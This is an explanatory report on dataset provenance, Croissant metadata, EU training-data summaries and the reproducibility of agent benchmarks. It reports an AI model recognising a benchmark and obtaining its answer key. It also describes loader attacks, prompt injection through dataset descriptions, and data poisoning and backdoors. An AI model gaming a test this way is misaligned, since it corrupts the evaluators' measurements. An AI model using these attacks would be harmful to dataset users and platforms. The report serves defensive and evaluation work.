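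The original sources were also hard to find. Volunteers read about 500 papers to work out where the text came from, because people who repackage datasets often cite only the previous package. Incomplete citation is a security problem as well as a legal one. If a Wikipedia dump turns out to contain planted text, a developer whose records name only the latest package can't tell whether that package includes the dump.

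Dataset authors were at least stating their terms more often. Only 12% of the datasets from 2023 had no licence, compared with 50% to 80% in the years before 2022. The terms had also become stricter, and 61% of the 2023 datasets barred commercial use.

### Permission that changes after the crawl

Websites were also becoming stricter. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the initiative's next large study, examined the sites behind C4, a public collection of web text, and similar collections. In less than a year, site owners had blocked crawlers from about 5% of the tokens through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. Nearly 45% of the tokens came from sites whose terms of service contained some kind of restriction.

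The two figures differ partly because of the tools owners have for stating their terms. An owner can write almost anything in terms of service, but a crawler can't reliably interpret them. Software can easily read a robots.txt file, but the file mostly just names crawlers and pages. *Consent in Crisis* calls for a middle option that would let an owner allow crawling for particular uses, such as search engines or AI that credits its sources.

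Site owners can also withdraw permission after one crawler has collected their data and before another visits. Lee and colleagues found Common Crawl's crawler named in 353,000 robots.txt files from sites in the CommonPool image list, even though the list came from Common Crawl, which obeys such files. They suspect that the owners added the rule after Common Crawl had archived their pages. A rule that names only Common Crawl's crawler wouldn't apply to someone who downloads the pictures today with a different one. A provenance record should therefore include the date of collection and the permission that applied then, though it won't settle whether anyone may download the same file now.

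### What a Croissant record contains

Croissant is a standard format for describing machine-learning datasets. MLCommons, an AI industry and research consortium, maintains it. The format launched in March 2024 with support from Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, according to Google Research's *Croissant*. A Croissant record is a text file stored alongside the data. It uses JSON-LD, a form of JSON in which each field name has a published definition, so that different programs read it the same way.

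A simplified record for the cookery dataset might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Home Recipes | Identifies the dataset |
| `license` | CC BY 4.0 | Allows reuse with credit to the author |
| `version` | 2.1.0 | Distinguishes this release from others |
| `isLiveDataset` | false | Tells users not to expect constant updates |
| `distribution` | `recipes.csv`, with its download address and SHA-256 hash | Lets a loader fetch the file and check it |
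| `recordSet` | One record per recipe, with a title (text) and a cooking time (whole number) | Tells a loader how to turn the file into rows |
| `prov:wasDerivedFrom` | The address of a cookery blog | Gives the source |

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every record to include a licence. It also strongly recommends a hash for each file in a versioned dataset, but a record without one is still valid. The licence can still be wrong, because the specification lets a hub generate a record from existing documentation, such as the dataset card, and an error there can be copied into the record.

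Some of the specification's examples contain hashes that can't be right. Several have 32 or 40 characters instead of 64, and one is the word "sha256". They are only illustrations, but if a publisher copied one, a strict loader would reject every download, even when the file was unaltered.

The `isLiveDataset` field is for data that keeps changing, such as a table of share prices with one file per year. MLCommons recommends publishing hashes for the finished years but not the current one, because every daily update would make the check fail. It also advises against changing the version number just because new rows have arrived. Two people could therefore download the same version a week apart and get different rows without any warning. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment on a live dataset should save a snapshot and compute its hash. Recording a cut-off date and ignoring later rows also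 works, as long as the publisher doesn't revise the earlier ones.

### Version 1.1

The newest version, 1.1, came out on 29 January 2026. Its main addition for provenance is guidance on using PROV-O, a web standard for describing how one thing came from another, what process produced it and who was responsible. Publishers can attach these details to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. For example, they can record that a program wrote all the captions in an image collection, or link each label to the person who chose it. The specification's example of linking labels to people includes each person's age and gender, so publishers should consider whether that much detail would identify them.

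Programs that use Croissant don't have to interpret the provenance fields. The specification leaves it to whoever reads a record to interpret terms from outside standards, so a loader can ignore these fields and still load the data correctly.

Version 1.1 also recommends machine-readable ways to express conditions of use. MLCommons (2026) hopes that agents will use these to check automatically whether they may use a dataset. That could save a lot of work, but only if the machine-readable terms match what the owner meant. In one of the specification's examples, the text describes a policy that allows general research, but the record below it allows health and medical use. A program would follow the record, even where a person might notice the mismatch.

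MLCommons reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant records. TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used machine-learning frameworks, can load these datasets. Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1, and the Open Data Institute (ODI) also lists the data companies Encord and HumanSignal as new adopters. The 700,000 figure is hard to use as a measure of good provenance because it counts any Croissant record. Large hubs add the records to their datasets' pages, and many of these records probably contain little that wasn't already on the page.

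*Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool that creates Croissant 1.1 records for data that its owners are not allowed to upload, such as hospital records, by examining the files where they are stored. The tool can detect file types and columns automatically, but it includes documentation for responsible use, such as how people collected the data and what its limits are, only if the user supplies it.

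### When the record tells a loader what to do

The loader that let attackers into Hugging Face in July 2026 took its settings from the dataset. A Croissant record is also a set of instructions written by the uploader. It specifies addresses for a loader to fetch, archives to unpack, files to read inside them and patterns for extracting values from text.

Croissant is much safer than a loading script because it offers a short list of operations instead of a programming language. The specification doesn't require loaders to evaluate templates, so the template injection could happen again only if a developer added that feature.

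The file-reading half of the July attack is a closer parallel. A loader that accepts any address in a record might contact a service on the company's internal network, and one that accepts any path might open a private file on its own disk. An archive can also unpack to an enormous size, and a badly written search pattern can keep a processor busy for hours. Hashes don't prevent any of this, because the person who wrote the malicious record also chose the hashes.

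Even reading the record can cause a network request. JSON-LD allows the definitions of the field names, called the context, to be stored at a web address, and some programs fetch that address before interpreting the record. According to its documentation, KiwiFS, a data tool that imports Croissant records, accepts contexts written inside the record, recognises MLCommons' standard one without going online, and refuses all others. It also limits document fetches to 32 MB and 60 seconds.

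A service that processes datasets should apply similar limits to the data files a record points to. It should also restrict which addresses and local paths the loader can open, and run the loader in a worker without credentials, as it would for any other upload.

MLCommons wants AI agents to use Croissant descriptions to find and compare datasets, which creates another risk. An uploader can write a false description or one that contains an indirect prompt injection. An agent looking for "licensed medical images" may choose a dataset because its description uses those words. Systems such as CaMeL, which track where each value came from while an agent runs, could at least mark the description as the uploader's claim.

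### What the security agencies advise

In May 2025, six security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly published voluntary advice, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice.

The agencies want developers to check hashes whenever they store or move data. The original publisher should sign the data, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. Developers should record every change in a signed log that allows new entries but no edits to old ones. For example, if a developer permanently crops a picture, the cropped version becomes a new entry with a note of the change. Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails.

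The agencies also recommend using authoritative sources and asking suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. Such a certificate gives limited assurance because it covers only what the supplier knows, so a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly.

For lists of web addresses, the agencies recommend the hash checks that Carlini and colleagues proposed, and they want curators to recheck the sites periodically. For sources like Wikipedia, they recommend that users take only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

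Raw web crawls are harder to check, because nobody examined the pages when the crawler saved them and there may be no trusted original to compare with. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sites. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many unrelated websites, which would be expensive for an attacker to arrange. This would also remove a lot of good material that appears on only one site, such as a museum's photographs of its own collection. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. Few developers of large language models are likely to follow that advice, because so much of their text comes from the web.

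The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data. This recommendation looks weaker now than it did in May 2025, because Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training text.

### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a record by computing a signature from the record's hash with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact record. If someone changes even one character of the licence after signing, the check fails. Signing a Croissant record also protects the file hashes inside it, so one signature can cover a large dataset.

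The signature doesn't make the record true. If the owner of the cookery dataset copies 300 recipes from a book still under copyright, writes that they came from a family notebook, and signs the record, every check will still succeed. The signature gives a buyer evidence of who made the false statement, which is useful if the buyer can find that person or has reason to trust them. A signature from an anonymous account gives little more than assurance that the same key holder published the earlier versions.

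Signatures can help when an attacker steals an account. The agents in the July intrusion couldn't have produced the owners' signatures with stolen Hugging Face credentials if the owners kept their signing keys elsewhere. Signatures protect only users who check for them and refuse unsigned files.

An attestation is a signed statement about how something was made. Suppose a company collects 10,000 recipes, removes 400 duplicates and converts the rest to Parquet. After each step, the program signs a statement with the hash of its input, its own version number and the hash of its output. An auditor can confirm that each step started with exactly what the previous one produced. If an employee changed a recipe between steps, the input hash of the later step would not match the output hash of the earlier one.

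An attacker who controls the program can make it sign false statements. If the workers that ran the agents' code in July had held signing keys, the agents could have altered the rows and signed the result. It is safer to have a second machine, run by someone else, repeat the step and compare hashes. That works well for removing duplicates but badly for text recognition, where Idahl and colleagues often got different text from identical PDFs.

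Hashing takes most of the computation because it reads every byte of the data, while the signature covers only a short value. One processor core hashing 500 MB per second would need about ten days for the 450 TB of pictures on DataComp's largest list, and a hundred cores would need two and a half hours. That is little computation compared with training a large model on the pictures. Keeping every cropped or resized version, as the agencies recommend, could cost more than hashing because it adds permanent storage. Someone also has to look after the keys, replace stolen ones and decide whose signatures to accept.

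### What the EU makes developers publish

The agencies' advice produces detailed records that a developer can keep private. The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a much less detailed summary of the model's training data, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published that July, sets out the form. The summary's main purpose is to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

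The amount of detail depends on the source:

- **Public datasets:** The developer must name and link to each "large" one, and describe the rest in general terms. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or images, used in training.
- **Licensed data:** The developer states whether it has licensing deals with rights holders, and for what types of data.
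- **Other private datasets:** The developer names the main ones only if their use is already public, and otherwise describes them generally.
- **Scraped websites:** The developer names its crawlers, gives the dates of collection and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **Data from users and AI models:** The developer states whether it trained on users' data and which of its services supplied it. It also names any commercially available models that generated training data.

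These rules leave large gaps for anyone investigating an attack. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave a dataset of 299 billion tokens unnamed, although 250 documents may be enough to create a backdoor. The template covers a dataset's name and link but not its version or hash, so two developers who trained on different versions could give the same answer. It also leaves out documents that a model retrieves while answering questions, unless the model learns from them, so the email in an EchoLeak attack would not appear.

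The figures for total size are also vague. A developer selects one of three ranges, and the middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

The Commission kept the summary short partly to protect trade secrets. Security is also a reason for some restraint, because an attacker using Carlini and colleagues' method would choose which expired domains to buy from a public list. But that doesn't justify omitting the version of a dataset the summary already names. A commit identifier would reveal very little more and would let outsiders examine the right files.

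The owner of a small website may not learn much from the summary, since the site could easily fall outside the top 10%. The Commission recommends that developers tell such owners on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

### The first summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for published summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft that wasn't labelled a summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Some of those companies' models were on the market before August 2025, so their summaries aren't due until August 2027, but newer models should already have had one.

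The researchers scored each document on up to 242 points, such as whether it named the developer and whether its answers were clear. They gave more weight to important questions and also counted optional ones, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a document breaks the law.

Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public research project, had the best summary, which scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. At one point, in response to a question about data sources, Microsoft wrote that it follows the law on personal information. Bria, an image company, trained only on licensed data. The template has few questions about such data, so Bria's summary scored 87% and 95% while disclosing relatively little. A developer can therefore score highly by answering the questions well, even if the public cannot trace the data.

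### Enforcement in late 2026

The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. It can now ask for corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

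It has few people for technical work of this kind. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Outsiders can help by filing complaints, and people who work with AI companies can use a confidential whistleblower channel, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The same article quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led work on the AI Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post.

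On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A request is an early step and doesn't mean the provider has broken a rule.

The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but it won't investigate whether a particular book or photograph was in the training data. A photographer who thinks a summary has left out her website can complain about it, but she would probably have to go to court to prove that a company used her pictures. The detailed internal records that the security agencies recommend could become evidence there.

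## Repeating agent tests when their data change: Inspect Evals and BrowseComp-Plus

Detailed records also help researchers test AI models. If a new model scores higher than an old one, the model may be better, or somebody may have changed the test's data or settings between the two runs. Inspect Evals, a shared collection of more than 200 AI tests, uses version numbers to help researchers tell which of these happened. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) created the collection with two research organisations, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, and volunteers write many of the tests.

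Repeating a published result is hard even when the data stay the same. The maintainers of Inspect Evals run a leading model on part of each new test and investigate if its score differs from the published one by more than 5%. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports that such differences are fairly common, because papers often leave out details of the model's setup.

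### What the number and letter mean

Each test in the collection has a version such as 4-B. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, contributors raise the number when a change, such as a corrected scoring rule, a new prompt or different data, could give the same model a different score. They raise the letter when a change affects how people run the test, for example by renaming a setting. Scores from 4-B are therefore comparable with those from 4-C but may not be with those from 5-B. A command written for 4-B may still fail in 4-C, or the reverse. Neither part goes down, so 5-B can follow 4-B but 5-A can't.

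The system depends on a contributor noticing that a change matters, and the number gives no idea of how much scores will move.

The tests run on Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. A test's author can tell Inspect to load a specific revision of a Hugging Face dataset, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.dataset*. The author can also name a branch, such as "main", but this doesn't fix the data, because a branch can change. If the author names no revision, Inspect downloads the dataset once and reuses that copy. Two laboratories that downloaded it at different times could therefore use different rows under the same version number.

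### MLE-bench loses two competitions

MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. The agent builds a model and submits its predictions, and the test checks whether they would have beaten the median entrant or won a medal. Inspect Evals doesn't store the data, so users download them from Kaggle after accepting each competition's rules.

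By February 2026 this no longer worked for two competitions, one about insults in online comments and one about right whales, because Kaggle had stopped letting anyone accept their rules. The table lists the main entries from the changelog in Inspect Evals' *MLE-bench*.

| Version | Date (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | 10 February | Skips the insults competition |
| 2-A | 16 February | Adopts the number-and-letter scheme |
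| 3-A | 19 February | Skips the whale competition |
| 4-B | 26 February | Raises the time limit to six minutes per competition and adds processor and memory settings |
| 5-B | 18 March | Pins the copy of MLE-bench's original code that the test uses |
| 6-D | 24 March | Moves that pin to another commit |
| 7-E | 21 April | Replaces the default agent |
| 7-F | 11 June | Adds settings for where the agent runs |

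Losing two of the 75 competitions had a larger effect on the cheaper "lite" set, which contained both and shrank from 22 to 20. If an agent had won medals in seven of the 22, including those two, its score would fall from 32% to 25% with no change in the agent.

The changelog entry for 5-B suggests that earlier versions copied whatever MLE-bench code was current when the user built the test's container. If so, two people could have run different code and both correctly reported version 4-B. The new default agent in 7-E also reminds a stalled model to submit its work, which may encourage models to submit earlier, according to the changelog.

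Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* says researchers can make scores comparable again by running either the old models on the new version of a test or the new model on the old version. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to find the commit just before a change and install the test from it. Rerunning old models can be expensive. MLE-bench's full data are 3.3 TB and take about two days to download and prepare. Going back to an old version won't restore the missing competitions for a new user, because the old code still has to get the data from Kaggle.

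If the old log has a separate result for each competition, the researcher can remove the two missing competitions from the old results and recalculate the average without rerunning the test. This doesn't work for the longer time limit, because nobody knows what the old model would have done with the extra time.

Chance variation is also easy to mistake for the effect of a version change. In Inspect Evals' example, GPT-4o beats the median entrant in 45.5% of the lite competitions on version 3-A and 59.1% on 4-B, and the guide attributes the increase to the longer time limit. But each score has a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of about 10.5 points. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, more than the 13.6-point difference itself. Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing two models question by question, which usually gives a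 more precise result.

Two tests can also share a name but differ greatly. The original *MLE-bench* project recommends at least three attempts with 24 hours and 36 virtual processors, while Inspect Evals defaults to one attempt, one processor and at most 30 messages. A model's score on one is therefore weak evidence of how it would score on the other.

Inspect Evals' MLE-bench and *MLRC-Bench* both have missing data. *MLRC-Bench* leaves out a weather-forecasting task by default because the task's dataset was already unavailable when the contributors wrote the code.

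### What a pin leaves open

Pinning a dataset's version doesn't prevent its deletion from the hub, and the loader may not stop when the pinned version is missing. In January 2026 a user reported in Hugging Face's GitHub issues that if `load_dataset` couldn't find a dataset on the hub, it used the latest copy on the user's disk and ignored the requested revision. A researcher who had pinned the March version but also had a June copy on disk could get the June rows.

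The loader prints a message that it is using the latest stored copy, so one commenter thought this was a missing feature, not a bug. But in a long automated run, people may miss the message. In April a contributor to Hugging Face's library proposed a fix and noted that the same thing happens when the user is offline. The report was still open in July. Until the loader changes, a test program should hash the rows it gets, compare the result with a saved hash, and stop if they differ.

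Pinning a dataset also doesn't prevent changes to images that the dataset only links to, such as those in LAION's lists, and it doesn't select the older loader that GAIA's original script needs.

Data stored on a different server can cause another problem. The `datasets` library uses a short value called a fingerprint to decide whether it can reuse a cached copy. According to a fix that a contributor proposed to Hugging Face in July 2026, the fingerprint depends on the file's modification time or its ETag, a label that a server gives to each version of a file. If the file changes but the server doesn't update the label, the fingerprint stays the same and the user can get old data. The maintainers hadn't yet replied to the contributor's diagnosis.

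The proposal adds the file's size to the fingerprint, which would detect many changes but not a correction of an answer from "B" to "C", because the file would stay the same length. A SHA-256 hash would detect both kinds of change but take longer to compute.

### Why a live web test changes every day

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find. A question might describe a person through five facts, each on a different website. People wrote the questions and checked that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't solve them, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). Agents answer by searching the live web.

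Two runs on different days are different tests even if every question stays the same, because the web changes between them. A site that contains one of the five facts may close, or a search engine may move a useful page from third place to fortieth. Somebody may also publish the answer, perhaps in a research paper that uses the question as an example.

Agents can change the web by taking the test. Some shopping sites automatically create a permanent public page for every search, according to *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post about findings from Anthropic. When an agent searches such a site for a clue, the new page's address can preserve part of the query, and a later agent may find that page.

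### Answers that leak through search

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents find a test's answers online. They used six sets of medical questions, many of which also appear on exam-preparation sites. Their main agent was Tongyi Deep Research, an open model from Alibaba that lets researchers see every search and page. Another language model judged whether a page gave away the answer. People checked the cases it had flagged on one set and found that about 95% were flagged correctly.

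The agent found a page with both the question and its answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set from Indian medical entrance exams. The share was between 1% and 8% in the other five sets.

On MedMCQA, the agent's accuracy rose from 19% to 79% within one turn of finding the answer. This somewhat exaggerates the effect, because Wang and colleagues counted a turn as wrong if the agent hadn't yet given an answer. The effect on the total score is much smaller, since the agent would have got many of the questions with leaked answers right anyway. Leaving out all of those questions lowers its MedMCQA score from 87% to about 85%.

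The paper reports that leaks can raise a score by up to 4%, based on 149 difficult questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. This figure seems to come from comparing the score on all 149 with the score on the 77 where the search results included no suspicious sites, but those 77 could be harder. The agent found an actual answer for only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers alone could have added at most two percentage points.

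Commercial agents also find leaked answers. Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, which are based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have raised its score much. Valyu, an agent that seems to search a narrower range of sources, found no leaked MedQA answers. But its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from medical papers that Valyu can search.

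*Agent2World* (2025) looked for leaked solutions in everything its research agent had retrieved for 50 programming tasks and found no run of ten tokens that matched a correct solution. This exact comparison would miss a rewritten solution.

A few answers in BrowseComp itself have leaked to the models being tested. Anthropic corrected its best single-agent score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. For a version with several agents, the company found 11 such cases, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. On two questions, the model identified the test and obtained the answer key, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*.

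These corrections are small, but Anthropic could make them only because it had kept records of what the model did. Someone with only the final score couldn't have told whether leaks accounted for 0.2 points or 20.

### BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) turned BrowseComp into *BrowseComp-Plus*, a test that other researchers can repeat. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. They dropped 124 questions because o3 failed to do this and another 137 because one or more of the pages wouldn't download, which left 1,005.

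Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking whether a person could answer each question from its pages alone. When something was missing, they looked for more pages. In total, 830 questions passed.

A collection with only useful pages would be too easy to search. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those and added the results as distractions. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of about six pages of evidence and 76 distracting pages per question.

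With the documents fixed, Chen and colleagues could change the search tool and keep everything else the same. They compared BM25, an older method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches meaning. The table shows the accuracy of six models from 2025.

| Model | Word matching | Meaning matching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
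| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

Changing the search tool changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro came third when the tool matched words and last when it matched meaning. In tests on the live web, each company's agent may use a different search service, so a reader can't tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the search service.

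GPT-4.1 got 93.5% of the questions right when it was given all the evidence for each one, so most of its failures in the ordinary test came from not finding the right pages. The search tool normally showed only the first 512 tokens of each page, and letting GPT-4.1 open whole pages raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

### What a fixed collection leaves out

BrowseComp-Plus is much smaller than the web. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues added enough pages to bring the collection to 9.8 million documents. They call it ten times larger, but by their own figures it is nearly a hundred times larger. They conclude that the size doesn't change the results. Meaning matching still beat word matching, but for Qwen3-32B its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They tested only two models, both with very low scores, so this is weak evidence of how strong agents would do in a larger collection.

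BrowseComp-Plus includes only the 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions for which o3 or a student could find evidence on pages that a program could download. These questions may be easier than the rest, so scores on the two benchmarks shouldn't be compared.

A fixed collection can also become a less reliable test over time. *CORE* (2026) still used the same 830 questions and 100,195 documents in November 2026. By then, developers could have trained newer models on text that included the questions, and freezing the documents does not prevent this.

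The biggest security omission in BrowseComp-Plus is that nobody can attack the collection after its release. The distracting pages are included because they resemble the right ones, not because somebody wrote them to deceive an agent. An agent could do very well on BrowseComp-Plus and still follow an instruction hidden in a web page or believe a newly published false page. Researchers could add such pages to a fixed collection, but the attacks would soon be old and known to developers.

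A test on the live web exposes an agent to new pages, broken sites and real attackers. But if a score changes, nobody can restore the old web to find out why. Saving every page an agent opened solves only part of the problem, because a different agent will run different searches and request pages that nobody saved.

A fixed collection is better for comparing models, because a difference in score is much more likely to come from the models. A developer about to release a search agent also needs live tests, preferably with all the agents run in the same week on the same search service. Larger fixed collections can bring fixed tests somewhat closer to live ones. *CORE* also tests agents on a November 2023 copy of Wikipedia with about 6 million pages, and on BrowseComp-Plus questions paired with a web collection that other researchers built for a different purpose.

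### What to record about a run

Few published results come with enough information to repeat them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one organisation had reported a score, so readers usually had no other organisation's score to compare it with.

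A record that could explain a changed score would include:

- The exact version of the model and its settings. On BrowseComp-Plus, the small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 13.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 34.6% at its highest.
- The version of the test, the commit of its code and the versions of the loader and other software. Inspect's logs already include the test's version and the versions of its main packages.
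- The commit of each dataset and a hash of each file. Hugging Face's hub can supply the commit and many of the hashes, according to *What are the best practices for detecting and fetching deltas*, a forum thread.
- The result for every question, including those that failed or that the program skipped.
- The agent's instructions, tools, time limit and hardware.
- The search method, the number of results and how much of each page the agent could read. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) has agents search BrowseComp-Plus's documents with ordinary command-line tools instead of a search index, so even naming the collection isn't enough.
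- For a live test, every search, the address and text of every page opened, the time, and the list of blocked sites.
- The program or model that marked the answers. BrowseComp-Plus uses GPT-4.1 for this, and another model might accept different answers.

Suppose an agent scores 62% in May and 55% in November on a live test. The researcher first checks whether the software, settings or questions changed. If they didn't, the researcher looks at the questions the agent got right only in May. The saved pages may show that a site has closed, that the search engine no longer returns a certain page, or that the agent found a leaked answer in May that somebody has since blocked. If the agent found the same pages both times but gave different answers, the researcher should repeat the run several times to see how much the score varies by chance.

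Publishing all this would expose the test questions and often the answers, because full logs contain them. Wang and colleagues want developers to reveal what their agents searched for and read, but also want to keep test answers off the open web. A laboratory can do both by publishing the versions, settings and hashes and giving the full logs only to registered researchers who agree not to repost them.
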